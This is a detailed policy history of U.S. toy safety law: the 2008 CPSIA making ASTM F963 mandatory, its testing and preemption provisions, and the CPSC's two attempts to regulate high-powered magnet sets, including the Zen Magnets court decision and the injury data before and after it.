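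The best practical reason for the amendment to make F963 binding was Congress's testing plan, which was aimed at lead. Both chambers wanted independent laboratories to test toys before sale, but the requirement would cover only binding rules. While the bill was pending, the Consumer Federation of America pointed out that few such rules existed for toys and that many toy hazards were covered only by F963. If F963 stayed voluntary, a laboratory would have to check a toy's paint for lead but would not have to check whether its magnets came out.

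Enforcement at the ports was another reason to make the standard mandatory. Customs can refuse entry to a product that breaks a mandatory standard without anyone having to prove that the individual product is dangerous. Collins's investigators had concluded that voluntary standards could deal with new hazards quickly but "lack the full force of law". F963 also existed already, and the Commission was in no state to write an alternative. In ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys*, Nelson praised the committee for recognizing the seriousness of the magnet hazard and quickly updating the standard. That nine-month update, which the Tribune had presented as a struggle over weak tests, became an argument for trusting the committee with federal law.

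The toy industry wanted part of this. In September 2007, the board of the Toy Industry Association asked for a federal requirement that companies hire independent laboratories to check a portion of their toys. bnconcepts' *Toy Makers Seek Standards for U.S. Safety* (2007), a reposted New York Times article, reported that leading companies already did such testing and that the proposal did not include a broad federal inspection program. The requirement would have added little cost for these companies, but would have forced competitors that skipped testing to start.

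By May 2008 the association was also asking for a "uniform" federal law and more money for the Commission, and urging Congress to finish the bill, according to the Safe Kids Business Champions Program (2008). Toy makers had gone to Congress in the early 1990s to avoid conflicting state labels, and the same concern probably influenced them again. Turning F963 into law also appealed to them because it left the drafting with a committee chaired by a vice president of their own association.

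Daniel Inouye, who led the Senate's negotiators, named five important provisions of the act that had come from the Senate, including the mandatory toy standard. He said that several of the five had at first met opposition from the administration, industry and the Commission's own chair, but did not say whether the toy standard was one of them. The trade association's known requests concern mandatory testing and a national law, and do not show that it asked for F963 itself to become binding. It would therefore go too far to say that the industry wrote the act. When the act was signed, the association's president welcomed it in Keithley (2008), *Federal Law a Tribute to Participatory Government*.

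Few legislators opposed the law. The House passed its bill unanimously in December 2007, and the Senate passed its version by 79 to 13 in March 2008. The final text passed by 424 to 1 in the House on July 30 and by 89 to 3 in the Senate the next day. Senator Jon Kyl, who voted against it, objected to lawsuits by state attorneys general, a public database of complaints and new protections for whistleblowers, but not to the toy standard.

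The act raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations to $15 million. It authorized $626 million for the Commission over five years and called for at least 500 staff by October 2013, though both depended on later appropriations. It also cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It set a new limit, falling in stages from 600 parts per million to 100, for lead anywhere in a children's product.

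### How section 106 works

Section 106 of the CPSIA made the toy standard law. It gave the 2007 edition, F963-07, as it stood when the act was signed on August 14, 2008, legal force 180 days later, on February 10, 2009. Under the U.S. Code, it counts as a standard issued under section 9 of the CPSA, so the Commission can enforce it like any other rule, although the Commission never had to make the findings section 9 requires. Congress left out the flammability provisions and anything that restated an existing federal rule.

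The negotiators did not intend to leave the committee's text alone. U.S. Congress' *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* (2008) calls it an "interim" standard pending evaluation. Within a year the Commission had to assess how well F963 dealt with six subjects:

- magnets
- toxic substances
- toys with spherical ends
- hemispheric objects, such as cups that can suffocate a child
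- cords, straps and elastics
- battery-operated toys

It then had another year to issue stricter rules where they would further reduce the risk of injury, using the simpler procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act. After that, it was to work through the rest of the code in the same way. The statute's aim is "the highest level of safety" that is feasible, a much more demanding test than the balance of costs and benefits in section 9.

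The review came nine months after the deadline, as a ten-page memo. In *Evaluation of the Toy Standard for Section 106 of the CPSIA*, Midgett (2010) listed concerns from staff, industry and consumer groups. He wrote that the limit on magnet strength needed independent study and that nobody had tested the magnet warning on consumers. Laboratories often skipped the test for normal use because they could not agree on what normal play was. Midgett described the memo as a basis for discussion and assigned no tasks. For several of the problems, he pointed to working groups at ASTM.

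In practice the code has changed mainly through subsection (g). When ASTM revises F963, it must notify the Commission, and the revision becomes federal law 180 days after the notice unless the Commission objects. The Commission can object only by determining, within the first 90 days, that the revision does not improve the safety of toys, in which case the old text stays in force. A revision can therefore become law without any action by the Commission, whereas under section 9 the agency must complete a long series of steps before a rule takes effect.

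The 2023 edition, F963-23, shows the timetable. The dates come from the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) and The Toy Association's *ASTM International Publishes Revised F963 Toy Standard* (2023).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 13, 2023 | ASTM publishes the new edition |
| October 23, 2023 | ASTM notifies the Commission, which starts both periods |
| November 2, 2023 | The Commission invites comments and later receives two |
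| January 18, 2024 | After a 4–0 vote, the Commission publishes a rule citing the new edition |
| January 21, 2024 | The 90 days for an objection end |
| April 20, 2024 | The new edition becomes binding |

The new edition required toys for children over eight that contained small batteries to survive the same rough handling as toys for younger children, and the screws on battery compartments had to stay attached. The committee also widened its requirements for materials that swell in water and can block a child's intestines. The earlier text had missed toys that were too big to swallow when sold but contained a smaller piece that would expand. The Consumer Federation of America and Kids in Danger, another consumer group, supported the edition. SGS, a testing company, thought the requirements for expanding materials could be stricter.

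The Commission agreed that more was needed and directed its staff to prepare a stricter proposal for water beads, small balls that swell in water. Congress had given it the power to do this in 2008. But in January 2024, 15 years after the code took effect, the federal toy standard was still ASTM's text with one part removed.

The 2017 revision of F963 included a clause, added without a committee ballot, that in effect exempted push and pull toys from a noise limit of 85 decibels. The Commission rejected the clause and accepted the rest of the edition. The committee then wrote a new limit of 94 decibels for noise that a child makes by moving such a toy, and the Commission judged this as protective as the limit in the 2016 edition. So the Commission has used its veto to stop the committee from weakening the law. But if the committee fails to address a hazard, a veto does not help, and the Commission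 still needs to write a rule itself.

Section 106 also limited states' power to set their own toy safety requirements. A state could keep an existing requirement if it filed it with the Commission within 90 days of the act. To add a new one, it needed an exemption, which the Commission had to grant if the requirement gave significantly more protection and did not unduly burden interstate commerce. Toy makers got most of the uniformity they had asked for, but they had to accept existing state rules.

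### Third-party testing

Before 2008, no federal law required a company to test a toy before selling it. Section 102 of the CPSIA requires manufacturers and importers to have children's products tested by an independent laboratory that the Commission has accepted. It covers products designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger. The company identifies the sections of F963 that apply to its toy and sends samples to the laboratory. If the samples pass, the company issues a Children's Product Certificate that lists those sections. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if the Commission is satisfied that management cannot influence its results.

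The testing requirement took effect gradually because the Commission first had to publish criteria for accepting laboratories. It had 30 days to do this for lead paint and 90 for small parts. According to Tenenbaum, testing to the whole toy standard became mandatory in January 2012, almost three years after the standard became law. CPSC says that a toy for 13-year-olds may have to meet F963 but does not need a laboratory test, and that laboratories do not have to check warning labels.

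Testing catches products that do not meet the specification, such as a batch with the wrong paint. It is less useful when the specification is vague, as with the normal-use test that laboratories were skipping. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Congress tried to counter this by requiring periodic audits and letting the Commission withdraw acceptance from a laboratory that yields to a manufacturer's influence.

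### Results and costs

Toy recalls fell sharply after the act. The Commission counted 172 in fiscal year 2008, 50 in 2009 and 34 in 2011. Recalls for lead fell from 19 in 2008 to 4 in 2011, and recalls for violating the magnet requirements also became less common after 2010.

It is hard to say how much of this the mandatory standard caused. Most of the fall in total recalls had happened by September 2009, when F963 had been binding for less than eight months and independent testing to the whole code was more than two years away. The recalls of 2007 and 2008 had also cleared out a backlog of bad products and frightened retailers and large manufacturers into testing more. Recall counts also depend on how hard the Commission looks. It was probably looking harder after 2008, with more staff and new powers at the ports, which makes the decline more impressive. But it could also stop more toys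 at the border that would once have led to recalls.

The law's effect on magnet safety is also hard to isolate because the voluntary standard changed first. Makers had magnet requirements from March 2007, almost two years before these became binding. The committee then revised them in the next edition, F963-08, which took legal force in August 2009. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the voluntary standard. The law added an obligation on companies that had ignored the standard, but nobody had measured how many there were. The evidence supports the conclusion that magnets in toys became less dangerous after 2007, but it cannot separate the effect of the requirements themselves from the effect of making them binding.

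The costs are easier to see, and they fell unevenly. A laboratory charges the same fee to test a design however many copies the maker sells. If a test costs $500, it adds a tenth of a cent to each toy in a run of 500,000 and $10 to each toy in a run of 50. The act made no general exception for small firms, so people who made wooden toys or dolls by hand faced the same requirements as Mattel, though they had nothing to do with the recalls of 2007. They organized as the Handmade Toy Alliance, whose appeals for relief appear in TDmonthly Magazine's trade digest (2009).

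The lead limits caused a different problem for shops, which could be left with goods that were legal when they bought them but that they could no longer sell. F963 applied only to toys made after it took effect, but the Commission's lawyers read the act as banning the sale of any product with too much lead after February 10, 2009, including existing stock.

Congress amended the act in August 2011, before testing to F963 became mandatory. It created an exception for small-batch manufacturers, those with no more than $1 million in annual sales of consumer products and no more than 7,500 units of the product in question. They must register with the Commission and still certify that their toys meet F963, but they do not need an outside laboratory to test for it. Congress kept independent testing for lead paint and small parts for all manufacturers. The amendments also applied the final cut in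 the lead limit, to 100 parts per million, only to products made after it took effect, so shops could sell their existing stock. Congress's only change to the toy standard itself was to exclude provisions that restated food and drug rules.

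## Magnet sets for adults and the rule a court struck down, 2009 to 2016

By the end of 2009, it was illegal to sell toys containing small, strong, loose magnets, except for some hobby and science kits for children over eight. But the toy standard, F963, covered only products "designed, manufactured, or marketed as a plaything for children under 14". A box of the same magnets labeled for ages 14 and up was not legally a toy, and no other federal rule limited the magnets' size or strength.

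Importers began selling magnet sets in 2008 as desk toys for adults. A typical set held 216 magnetic balls, each about 5 mm across, which the owner could build into shapes. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnet Sets* (2014), the text of the first magnet rule, Americans bought about 2.7 million sets between 2009 and mid-2012, at an average price of about $25. Nearly 90 percent came from one company, Maxfield & Oberton, which called them Buckyballs.

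The toy standard covered products for children under 14, and Buckyballs were first labeled "13+". Customs officers held a shipment in February 2010, and the Commission sent the company a notice of noncompliance in March. The company then raised the age on the label to 14 without changing the magnets. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnet Sets* (2012), the proposal for the rule, records that the agency's specialists thought the product suited children from age nine. Many buyers apparently agreed, since about a third of 53 adults who reviewed one brand on Amazon had bought it for a child between 8 and 11.

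### How two magnets injure the bowel

The first child in the Commission's files on magnet sets was a nine-year-old boy who swallowed seven magnetic balls while imitating a body piercing. Swallowed magnets are dangerous when they travel through the body separately, but he was unhurt because the balls had stuck together and passed through him as a single lump.

The intestine lies folded in the abdomen, so two swallowed magnets can be far apart along its length and still have only two thin walls between them. Once they are close enough to attract, they snap together and clamp the walls between them. The pressure on the trapped tissue exceeds the pressure in its capillaries, so blood stops flowing and the tissue dies. The magnets also squeeze fluid out of the tissue, which lets them move closer and grip harder. A hole can then open, and the contents of the gut leak into the abdominal cavity and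 infect it. The clamped loops can also block the bowel or make it twist around itself (volvulus). Surgeons sometimes have to remove long sections of bowel, and scar tissue from the operation can cause new obstructions years later.

Doctors can easily miss these injuries because the early symptoms look ordinary and standard scans do not show whether a swallowed object is magnetic. A doctor who mistakes the magnets for beads may send the child home to wait for them to pass.

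Toddlers swallowed magnets because they put most things in their mouths. In half of the reported cases among 8- to 15-year-olds, the child had been imitating a piercing by placing magnets on both sides of the tongue, lip or cheek. One girl wanted to see whether they would stick to her braces. Magnetic balls that jump toward each other at the back of the mouth can trigger the swallowing reflex before a child can take them out. By June 2014 the Commission had reports of 100 cases that involved or possibly involved magnet sets. Sixty-one of these children went to the hospital, and a 19-month-old girl died in August 2013.

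### The flux index

F963 estimates a magnet's pull with a number called the flux index:

flux index = B² × A

B is the magnetic field at the magnet's surface in kilogauss (kG), measured with a probe about 0.38 mm above the surface. A is the area, in square millimeters, of the magnet's largest cross-section perpendicular to the line between its poles. The unit of B²A is therefore kG² mm².

A 5 mm ball has a cross-section of π × 2.5², or 19.6 mm². If its field is 4.2 kG, its flux index is 4.2² × 19.6, or about 346. That is realistic for neodymium, since CPSC measured balls of this size at 300 to 400 for its later rule, having given a range of 400 to 500 in 2014. The limit in F963 is 50. To pass, a 5 mm ball would need a field just under 1.6 kG, which would probably make it too weak to build with. A magnet of any strength passes if it is too big to fit inside the small-parts test cylinder, which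 for a ball means a diameter of at least 31.7 mm.

The toy committee had settled on a limit of 50 because the magnets in toys that injured children all measured more than 70. One commenter on the 2012 proposal wanted testers to take the reading 1 mm from the surface, the thickness of two layers of a child's gut wall. The Commission answered that the magnets squeeze the walls thinner than that. Other commenters worried, as a Commission engineer had in 2008, about weak magnets stacking together. Staff agreed that this might happen but could not test it, because no set on the market had magnets weak enough.

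### What the Commission tried first

In March 2010, along with the new age label, Maxfield & Oberton agreed to add warnings and stop supplying shops that sold only children's products. It also agreed to ask other shops that sold mainly to children to sign a promise not to market the sets to children. Between then and June 2012, the Commission learned of 47 more cases of swallowed magnets, 26 of them involving the company's product.

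During 2011 the Commission sent similar notices to other sellers and urged those without age labels to add them. It was still finding new online sellers with the wrong labels in spring 2012. In November 2011 it released a public warning video with the help of two manufacturers. It had received 22 reports before the video and received another 28 in the eight months after.

These numbers show that labels and warnings did not end the injuries, but they don't show that the warnings had no effect, because sales were growing quickly and a public warning also teaches parents and doctors to report what they see. The way the injuries happened is better evidence against warnings. A 5 mm ball has no room for a warning, and people who handle a set at a friend's house may never see the box. Parents are unlikely to believe that a 12-year-old will put magnets in their mouth. Several owners had tried to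 keep the sets away from children and did not know they had failed until a child became ill.

In May 2012 the Commission began trying to remove the product from sale. It asked 13 importers what they knew about injuries, and 11 agreed to stop selling. Maxfield & Oberton and Zen Magnets, a small company in Colorado, refused. In July and August the Commission brought administrative cases against both, seeking orders that would make them stop sales and offer refunds. In December it brought a third case, against Star Networks, which had agreed to stop selling and then started again.

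Maxfield & Oberton closed that same month. The Commission's case also named Craig Zucker, one of the company's officers, as an individual, which helped make Buckyballs a cause for critics of regulation. *Circuit court strikes down CPSC rule on adult magnet sets* (2016), a post on the legal blog Overlawyered, called the case a "vendetta". Supporters could buy Liberty Balls, 33 mm magnetic balls that were large enough to be legal and were apparently sold to pay for the defense. Liberty Balls had brought in about $250,000 by March 2014, while the small magnets had earned roughly $1.7 million a month. The case ended in a May 2014 settlement that set up a trust to carry out a recall.

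Stopping sales had a much clearer effect on the market than warnings had. Americans had been buying about 800,000 sets a year, and after 2012 they bought fewer than 25,000. Reports to the Commission fell from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and to two in the first half of 2014.

Sales fell 97 percent, but the national estimate of annual injuries treated in emergency departments fell only about 17 percent. The Commission estimated 2,138 injuries from January 2009 to June 2012, and 2,900 from January 2009 through the end of 2013. The last 18 months therefore account for 762, or about 508 a year, down from about 611 a year in the earlier period. Families still had sets they had bought earlier, which explains part of the gap. Many of the cases in the estimate may also never have involved magnet sets, a question that became a central issue in court.

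### From proposal to rule

The Commission voted 4–0 in August 2012 to propose a rule, as CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2012) shows. The proposal applied F963's limits on size and strength to magnet sets for adults. The agency had no voluntary standard to defer to. Some importers had asked ASTM to write one on labels and marketing, but two years later ASTM had not formed a committee. Zen announced its own "voluntary standard," under which shops would sell only to adults and remind them aloud to keep magnets away from mouths. The Commission replied that one company's policy was not a voluntary standard under the statute.

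More than 5,000 people commented on the rule. Nearly all the medical professionals supported it, while many other commenters blamed careless parents or defended the magnets as art materials and teaching aids. The Commission rejected milder measures. Child-resistant packaging only has to keep out children under five, and most of the victims were older. A bitter coating does not prevent the first swallow, and a toddler may swallow several magnets at once. The Commission also said it had no power to regulate where shops could sell the sets.

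CPSC published the final rule on October 3, 2014, after another vote without opposition. The fifth commissioner, Ann Marie Buerkle, did not take part. In CPSC's *Statement on the Final Rule for Magnet Sets* (2014), she wrote that taking part would be "inappropriate at this time". The rule covered magnets "intended, marketed or commonly used" for entertainment, so a seller could not avoid it by calling them science kits. It also covered individual balls, which Zen sold for ten cents each.

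In the required comparison of the rule's benefits and costs, the Commission estimated that magnet sets caused 929 injuries a year that needed medical care, 610 of them treated in emergency departments. It valued these injuries at $28.6 million, about 70 percent of it for pain and suffering. It estimated the rule's costs as at most $6 million a year in lost profits for sellers, plus "some unknown quantity of lost utility" for buyers. As an illustration, it said that if buyers had been willing to pay an average of $10 more per set than they did, their loss would be $8 million.

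The rule took effect on April 1, 2015, but initially stayed in force for only about three hours. Zen asked the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit to suspend it that day, and the court did so that afternoon or soon after, according to Mintz's *Tenth Circuit Stays April 1 Effective Date of CPSC's Magnets Safety Rule* (2015). Zen argued that the Commission's method gave a similar estimate of injuries for 2006 to 2009, before the sets were widely on sale. Government lawyers Mizer, Freeman and Jed replied in *Opposition to Motion for Stay and Injunction Pending Petition for Review* (2015) that the agency had been open about its imperfect data and had no better data to use. The Tenth Circuit lifted the suspension on April 20 in its *Order Denying Stay* (2015), and the rule remained in force for the next 19 months.

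### Zen Magnets v. CPSC

On November 22, 2016, the court struck down the rule by two votes to one. Ebel (2016), joined by Neil Gorsuch, held in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the Commission's findings on the risk of injury and the public's need for the product were too incomplete for a court to review. The majority did not find that the magnets were safe or decide how many injuries would justify a rule.

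They first objected that the Commission had counted injuries only up to June 2012, just before most sellers left the market, although its own figures showed a decline afterward. An agency that relies on old data when newer data point the other way has to explain why. The Commission said briefly that the earlier period best showed how the market would work without government action, an explanation Ebel called "conclusory". He reasoned that if injuries had fallen because the Commission was enforcing the existing toy standard, a new rule might do less good than the Commission claimed.

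The second objection was to the injury count. The national estimate for the period was based on 86 cases from the sample of hospitals. In nine of them, the emergency-room notes named a brand of magnet set. Staff had classified the other 77, or 90 percent, as only "possibly" involving one, because the notes contained words such as "magnetic ball" or "BB size magnet". "Almost anything is 'possible,'" Ebel wrote. The true number of injuries could be anywhere from 90 to 900 a year, and the Commission had given the court no way to tell where in that range it fell.

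Finally, the Commission had not properly considered the magnets' use in education and research. A physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory had written that he used them in class, and a high school biology teacher used them to explain protein structure. The Commission had not asked how common such uses were or whether other products could replace the magnets. The words "commonly used" made this omission more serious, because a set a teacher bought for class would be illegal to sell if other customers commonly played with it.

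All three judges rejected Zen's argument that the Commission had not given fair notice of the change in wording. The majority did not decide whether the rule was really a ban, which would have required a further finding.

Robert Bacharach, the dissenting judge, would have upheld the rule. He noted that nobody had objected to the choice of years during the comment period, which normally bars a challenger from raising the point in court, and that Zen had not answered this argument in its briefs. The majority excused the failure to object because it considered the flaw obvious, but Bacharach thought the Commission's explanation was reasonable. He also listed evidence that did not depend on the 86 cases. A survey of doctors had found a sharp rise in injuries from 2008 to 2012. Another study found that cases had fallen from 2007 to 2009, after the toy recalls, and started rising again in the year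 magnet sets became popular, which contradicted Zen's claim that the sets' arrival had made no difference. Bacharach also thought the Commission had adequately addressed the magnets' use in education by answering that weaker magnets and industrial ones would remain available.

### Was the court right?

Supporters of the ruling saw the case as a small business defending itself against an agency that had ignored its own statute. Nancy Nord, a former commissioner who had voted for the 2012 proposal, said in a press release from Zen Magnets that the agency could protect consumers "without disregarding basic notions of due process". The rule took a legal product away from millions of adults, most of whom had used it without harm, and the Commission had not fully weighed what they would lose.

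The best argument for the ruling is that whether the benefits exceeded the costs depended on the uncertain cases. If only the nine confirmed cases had involved magnet sets, and each case carried equal weight, the benefits would have been about $3 million a year, half of the estimated loss to sellers alone. About 18 of the 86 cases would have had to involve magnet sets to cover that loss, and about half of the 86 to cover the illustrative loss to buyers as well. The Commission could have narrowed the range by contacting a sample of the families in the other 77 cases. The estimate of benefits also included $8.6 million for hospital admissions, a number that the Commission's own staff described as unreliable because it came from so few cases.

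The Commission's estimate could have been too low as well as too high. It had left out another 230 sampled cases in which the notes mentioned a magnet but not its type. These represented about 1,526 emergency visits a year, two and a half times the number it counted. Ebel answered that he objected to the estimate's uncertainty, not its size. But emergency-room staff rarely write down a brand, so a court that requires one would make it very hard to regulate any product using NEISS data.

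The Commission also had better evidence about the product than the nine cases alone. Of 109 reports of swallowed magnets that reached it by other routes, 83 definitely involved magnet sets. Publicity about the sets may have inflated that share, so it cannot simply replace the missing figure. But a share that high makes it hard to believe that only a tenth of the "possible" cases involved magnet sets.

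The majority's first objection looks weaker as economics than as law. Injuries had fallen mainly because the Commission had persuaded or forced nearly every seller to leave the market, including those that sold only to adults. Enforcing the toy standard alone would not have had that effect. The agreements bound only the companies that had signed them, and the Commission had found that Chinese factories could supply any new seller. If reducing injuries makes an agency's rule harder to defend, the agency has a reason to leave a dangerous product on sale until the rule is finished.

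The Commission had also used the same years to estimate both benefits and costs. With sales of 25,000 sets a year, the benefits would have been smaller, but lost profits would have fallen too, from $6 million to less than $200,000. The Commission could have given most of this reasoning in 2014, but it put almost none of it in the rule. A court may not supply reasons that an agency failed to give, so the majority had firm legal grounds to send the question back.

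The objection about schools was the easiest to meet. The Commission could have exempted magnets sold only to educators and researchers, or surveyed how those buyers used them, without weakening the protection for children at home.

Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Gravely Concerned with Court Ruling Overturning Ban on High-Powered Magnets* (2016) gave the response of consumer groups and pediatricians the next day. Nobody in the case disputed the hazard. Even Ebel had written that the magnets could pose a "grave danger" when misused, but his decision removed the rule immediately and left Zen free to sell its sets again. The Commission deleted the rule's text from the federal regulations in March 2017 and did not finish a replacement until 2022.

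## What happened without the magnet rule, and the second attempt, 2017 to 2025

After the court's decision in November 2016, no federal rule limited the strength of magnet sets for adults, and the sets came back on sale, mostly online. In late 2018 a contractor for the Commission found 69 sellers of magnet sets on internet platforms. By 2020 only nine of them still sold the sets, but 29 new sellers had appeared, according to CPSC. The typical set still had 216 balls about 5 mm across, and it now sold for less than $20. The decision also gave researchers an unusual chance to study how injuries change after a safety rule is removed.

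### Ingestions before, during and after the first rule

CPSC divided its estimates of emergency-department visits for swallowed magnets into three periods. The estimates leave out children's toys covered by F963, science kits and household items such as kitchen magnets, but include magnets that staff could not trace to any product.

| Period | Sampled cases | Estimated visits a year | 95 percent confidence interval |
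|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013, before the first rule | 395 | 2,300 | 1,580 to 3,020 |
| 2014–2016, first rule announced and in force | 200 | 1,300 | 790 to 1,810 |
| 2017–2021, after the court struck it down | 524 | 2,400 | 1,690 to 3,110 |

The intervals are calculated from the coefficients of variation that CPSC published. They overlap a little, but CPSC reports that the middle period was significantly lower than the other two. The raw counts follow the same pattern, with about 99 sampled cases a year in the first period, 67 in the second and 105 in the third, so the statistical weights did not create it. Estimates for single years vary more: 2,700 in 2012, 2,000 in 2013, 1,200 in 2015, 1,400 in 2016 and 2,900 in 2017. The 2019 estimate was 1,800, which is not significantly higher than in 2015 or 2016.

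The number fell and then rose again, so any other explanation has to account for both changes. This makes the evidence stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, where anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Doctors may have become better at recognizing swallowed magnets, for example, but that would have pushed the count up in 2015 as well as in 2018. There is still no comparison group, such as a similar country where the sets stayed on sale throughout, and only one reversal.

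### Whether the rule caused the change

The fall began too early for the rule to have caused all of it. CPSC treated 2014 as a rule year, although the rule took effect in April 2015. It reasoned that sellers had known the likely limits since the 2012 proposal and probably took steps to comply early. *2022 in scope comparison*, a critique by the lead challenger to the second rule, argues that this choice of dates appears to exaggerate the first rule's success.

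The year 2013 is a bigger problem for the Commission than 2014, because it counts as a year "before" the rule even though nearly every seller had left the market by the end of 2012. Moving it into the middle period hardly changes the averages, which become about 2,400, 1,500 and 2,400 a year, but the middle average then reflects the sellers' departure as well as the rule. *Ball Magnets Clicked Together on the Epiglottis*, a medical case report, cites earlier research in which ingestions fell by 13 percent a year between 2012 and 2015. The rule was in force for only the last nine months of that period.

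The data therefore compare years when strong magnet sets were hard to buy with years when they were easy to buy. The sets were removed mainly through recalls and lawsuits. The rule itself probably kept new sellers out, and new sellers did arrive once the rule was gone.

Academic researchers chose periods that fit the market better. HealthDay (2020) described a research letter by Michael Flaherty and colleagues that compared 2009 to 2012, 2013 to 2016 and 2017 to 2019, and found that emergency visits tracked the federal changes. *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States* (2020) compared the last two periods and found that suspected ingestions rose from 1,598 to 2,826 a year, according to a summary on a medical blog, Guts and Growth's *Outcome of Zen Magnets v Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). Both studies used NEISS, as CPSC did, so they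 test the Commission's choice of years but not its data source.

The industry groups that challenged the second rule suggested that magnet cases might simply have followed a general rise in swallowed objects. Moritz (2025), writing for the court in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, pointed out that the graph in the groups' own brief showed magnet cases rising from 2017, before the increase in other small objects. A general rise also cannot explain why magnet cases had fallen earlier.

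The hardest problem is that emergency-room notes did not identify the product in 75 percent of the estimated ingestions. Among the sampled cases where staff could identify the product, 245 involved magnet sets, other magnetic amusements or jewelry, and 65 involved something else. In the Commission's more detailed incident reports, the split was 286 to 33. If the unidentified cases resembled the identified emergency cases, about four in five involved the kinds of product the Commission wanted to regulate. This assumes that doctors are about equally likely to record each kind of product, which the data cannot confirm.

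CPSC also argued that many of the unidentified magnets must have come from magnet sets, because cases fell when the sets were off the market. That is plausible, but it assumes that removing the sets caused the fall, so it can't also be evidence for that claim.

The size of the fall suggests that the Commission's count in the 2014 rule was too low. The Commission had attributed 610 emergency visits a year to magnet sets, but the yearly estimate for all these magnets fell by about 1,000. Either some of the cases it left out also involved magnet sets, or something else helped reduce the number.

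*Calls to Poison Centers About High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* (Dattner, 2021) describes a study of 5,738 cases reported to poison centers between 2008 and October 2019. Cases fell by a third after the sets left the market, to 281 a year from 2012 to 2017, then rose to 1,249 a year in 2018 and 2019. The later rate is 444 percent of the earlier one, so the increase was actually 344 percent, the figure CPSC gives.

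Even the corrected increase is much steeper than the 85 percent rise in the emergency estimates. The choice of years does not explain the difference. The poison-center study included 2017, when emergency visits peaked, in its low period, and a similar peak in calls would have made the later rise look smaller. Calls depend on a parent or doctor deciding to phone, so publicity can increase them without any change in injuries. The study also counted all magnets, including weak ones. It supports the emergency data in showing a rise but is a poor guide to the size of that rise.

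The return of magnet sets is still the most likely cause of most of the increase. Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. went further in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *New Safety Standard for Small Powerful Magnets Will Save Kids*, writing that the judges had "created an avoidable tragedy" and that serious injuries had nearly doubled. But the estimates he used count all emergency visits for swallowed magnets, and only about a fifth of those patients were admitted or transferred to another hospital.

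### The 25-hospital study

Leah Middelberg, an emergency physician who led the poison-center study, also led a study of how badly these magnets hurt children. She and her colleagues examined the records of 596 patients aged 21 or younger treated at 25 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019. Nearly all had swallowed high-powered magnets, though a few had put them in their noses or ears.

In just over half the cases, the magnets passed without a procedure. According to CPSC's summary, 276 patients needed surgery, an endoscopy (in which a doctor retrieves the magnets through a flexible tube), or both. Eighty-five of them had surgery. More than half of all patients stayed in the hospital, for a median of three days, and four went into intensive care.

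Serious complications occurred in 57 patients, or 9.6 percent, most commonly holes in the bowel and fistulas (abnormal passages between parts of the body, such as two loops of intestine). None of the patients died. Moritz wrote in the opinion that nearly 10 percent died, apparently mistaking the complication rate for a death rate.

Children's hospitals often receive the most difficult cases, so these rates probably overstate the danger of a typical ingestion. Because the study has no patients from before 2017, it also cannot show whether injuries increased. But it included only confirmed exposures to high-powered magnets, so it avoids the national estimates' problem of unidentified products.

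When Middelberg, Leonard and colleagues later asked families about the magnets, the families could identify the manufacturer in only 16.1 percent of cases (*Warning labels and high-powered magnet exposures*, 2022). That helps explain why the emergency-room notes the court criticized in 2016 so rarely named a brand.

### Six standards that left a gap

Families in the survey also reported a warning in 28 cases and said they had read it in 13 of them. Almost half thought the magnets were children's toys. Warnings were the main protection in a new voluntary standard that the Commission had to consider before it could regulate again.

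No such standard for adult magnet sets existed in 2014. An ASTM subcommittee, the one some manufacturers had threatened to leave over a stricter proposal, started work on one in 2019 and approved it in February 2021 as F3458. The standard required warnings, instructions, a container that is hard for young children to open, and a way to check that every magnet was back inside. Manufacturers also had to make reasonable efforts to prevent online sales to children under 14. The standard defined a dangerous magnet by the same flux index of 50 that the toy standard used, but still allowed such magnets in the sets.

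The Commission reviewed F3458 alongside five other standards. One of them, F963, was already mandatory for toys.

| Standard | Products | Treatment of small, strong magnets |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F963-17 | Toys for children under 14 | Prohibited, except in some science kits |
| ASTM F2923-20 | Jewelry for children 12 and under | Prohibited, but many items for ages 8 and up need only a warning |
| ASTM F2999-19 | Jewelry for people over 12 | A recommended warning |
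| ASTM F3458-21 | Magnet sets for ages 14 and up | Warnings, packaging and sales requirements |
| EN 71-1 (European) | Toys for children under 14 | Essentially the same limits as F963 |
| ISO 8124-1 (international) | Toys for children under 14 | Largely the same limits as F963 |

The Commission knew little about how many makers followed the jewelry and magnet-set standards, so it argued instead that the standards were too weak, which was enough under section 9. A company could follow all six standards and still sell 216 loose magnetic balls with a flux index of 300 to 400, as long as it labeled them for ages 14 and up and packaged them properly. Children would find the magnets at home or at a friend's house.

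CPSC's incident files included at least 66 cases in which the product carried both a magnet warning and either an age label or a warning that it was not for children, and only 14 in which it reportedly had none of these. Nobody knows how many labeled sets were in homes without incident, so the labels may have helped, but children still swallowed magnets from labeled products.

Packaging had a similar weakness. About 59 percent of the estimated ingestions involved children old enough to open child-resistant containers. A container also protects nobody unless the owner puts every magnet back, but some sets contain thousands of pieces, and people leave the sculptures they build on display.

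The toy standard, by contrast, seemed to work for the products it covered. Staff found only seven incidents in which magnets from children's toys had attracted each other through body tissue, and none of those toys met the standard. The standard's limit on magnet size and strength was therefore an obvious choice for the new rule.

### The rule of 2022

The poison-center researchers supported the Magnet Injury Prevention Act, a bill that would have limited the magnets in sets. The Commission instead used its own authority again, so it had to make all the section 9 findings a second time. It voted 4–0 to propose a rule, which it published in January 2022, and 5–0 to issue the final version that September. The rule applied to products made after October 21, 2022.

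The second rule covers more than magnet sets. It applies the toy standard's limits on magnet size and strength to consumer products that have loose or separable magnets and are meant for use as jewelry or for entertainment, mental stimulation or stress relief.

More than 700 people and organizations commented on the proposal. Doctors and consumer groups mostly supported it, while individual buyers, several manufacturers and hobby groups mostly opposed it. Opponents asked why the Commission would ban magnets when trampolines, fireworks and knives remained legal. The Commission answered that people can see those dangers, but parents have little reason to suspect that swallowing two small magnetic balls can injure a child.

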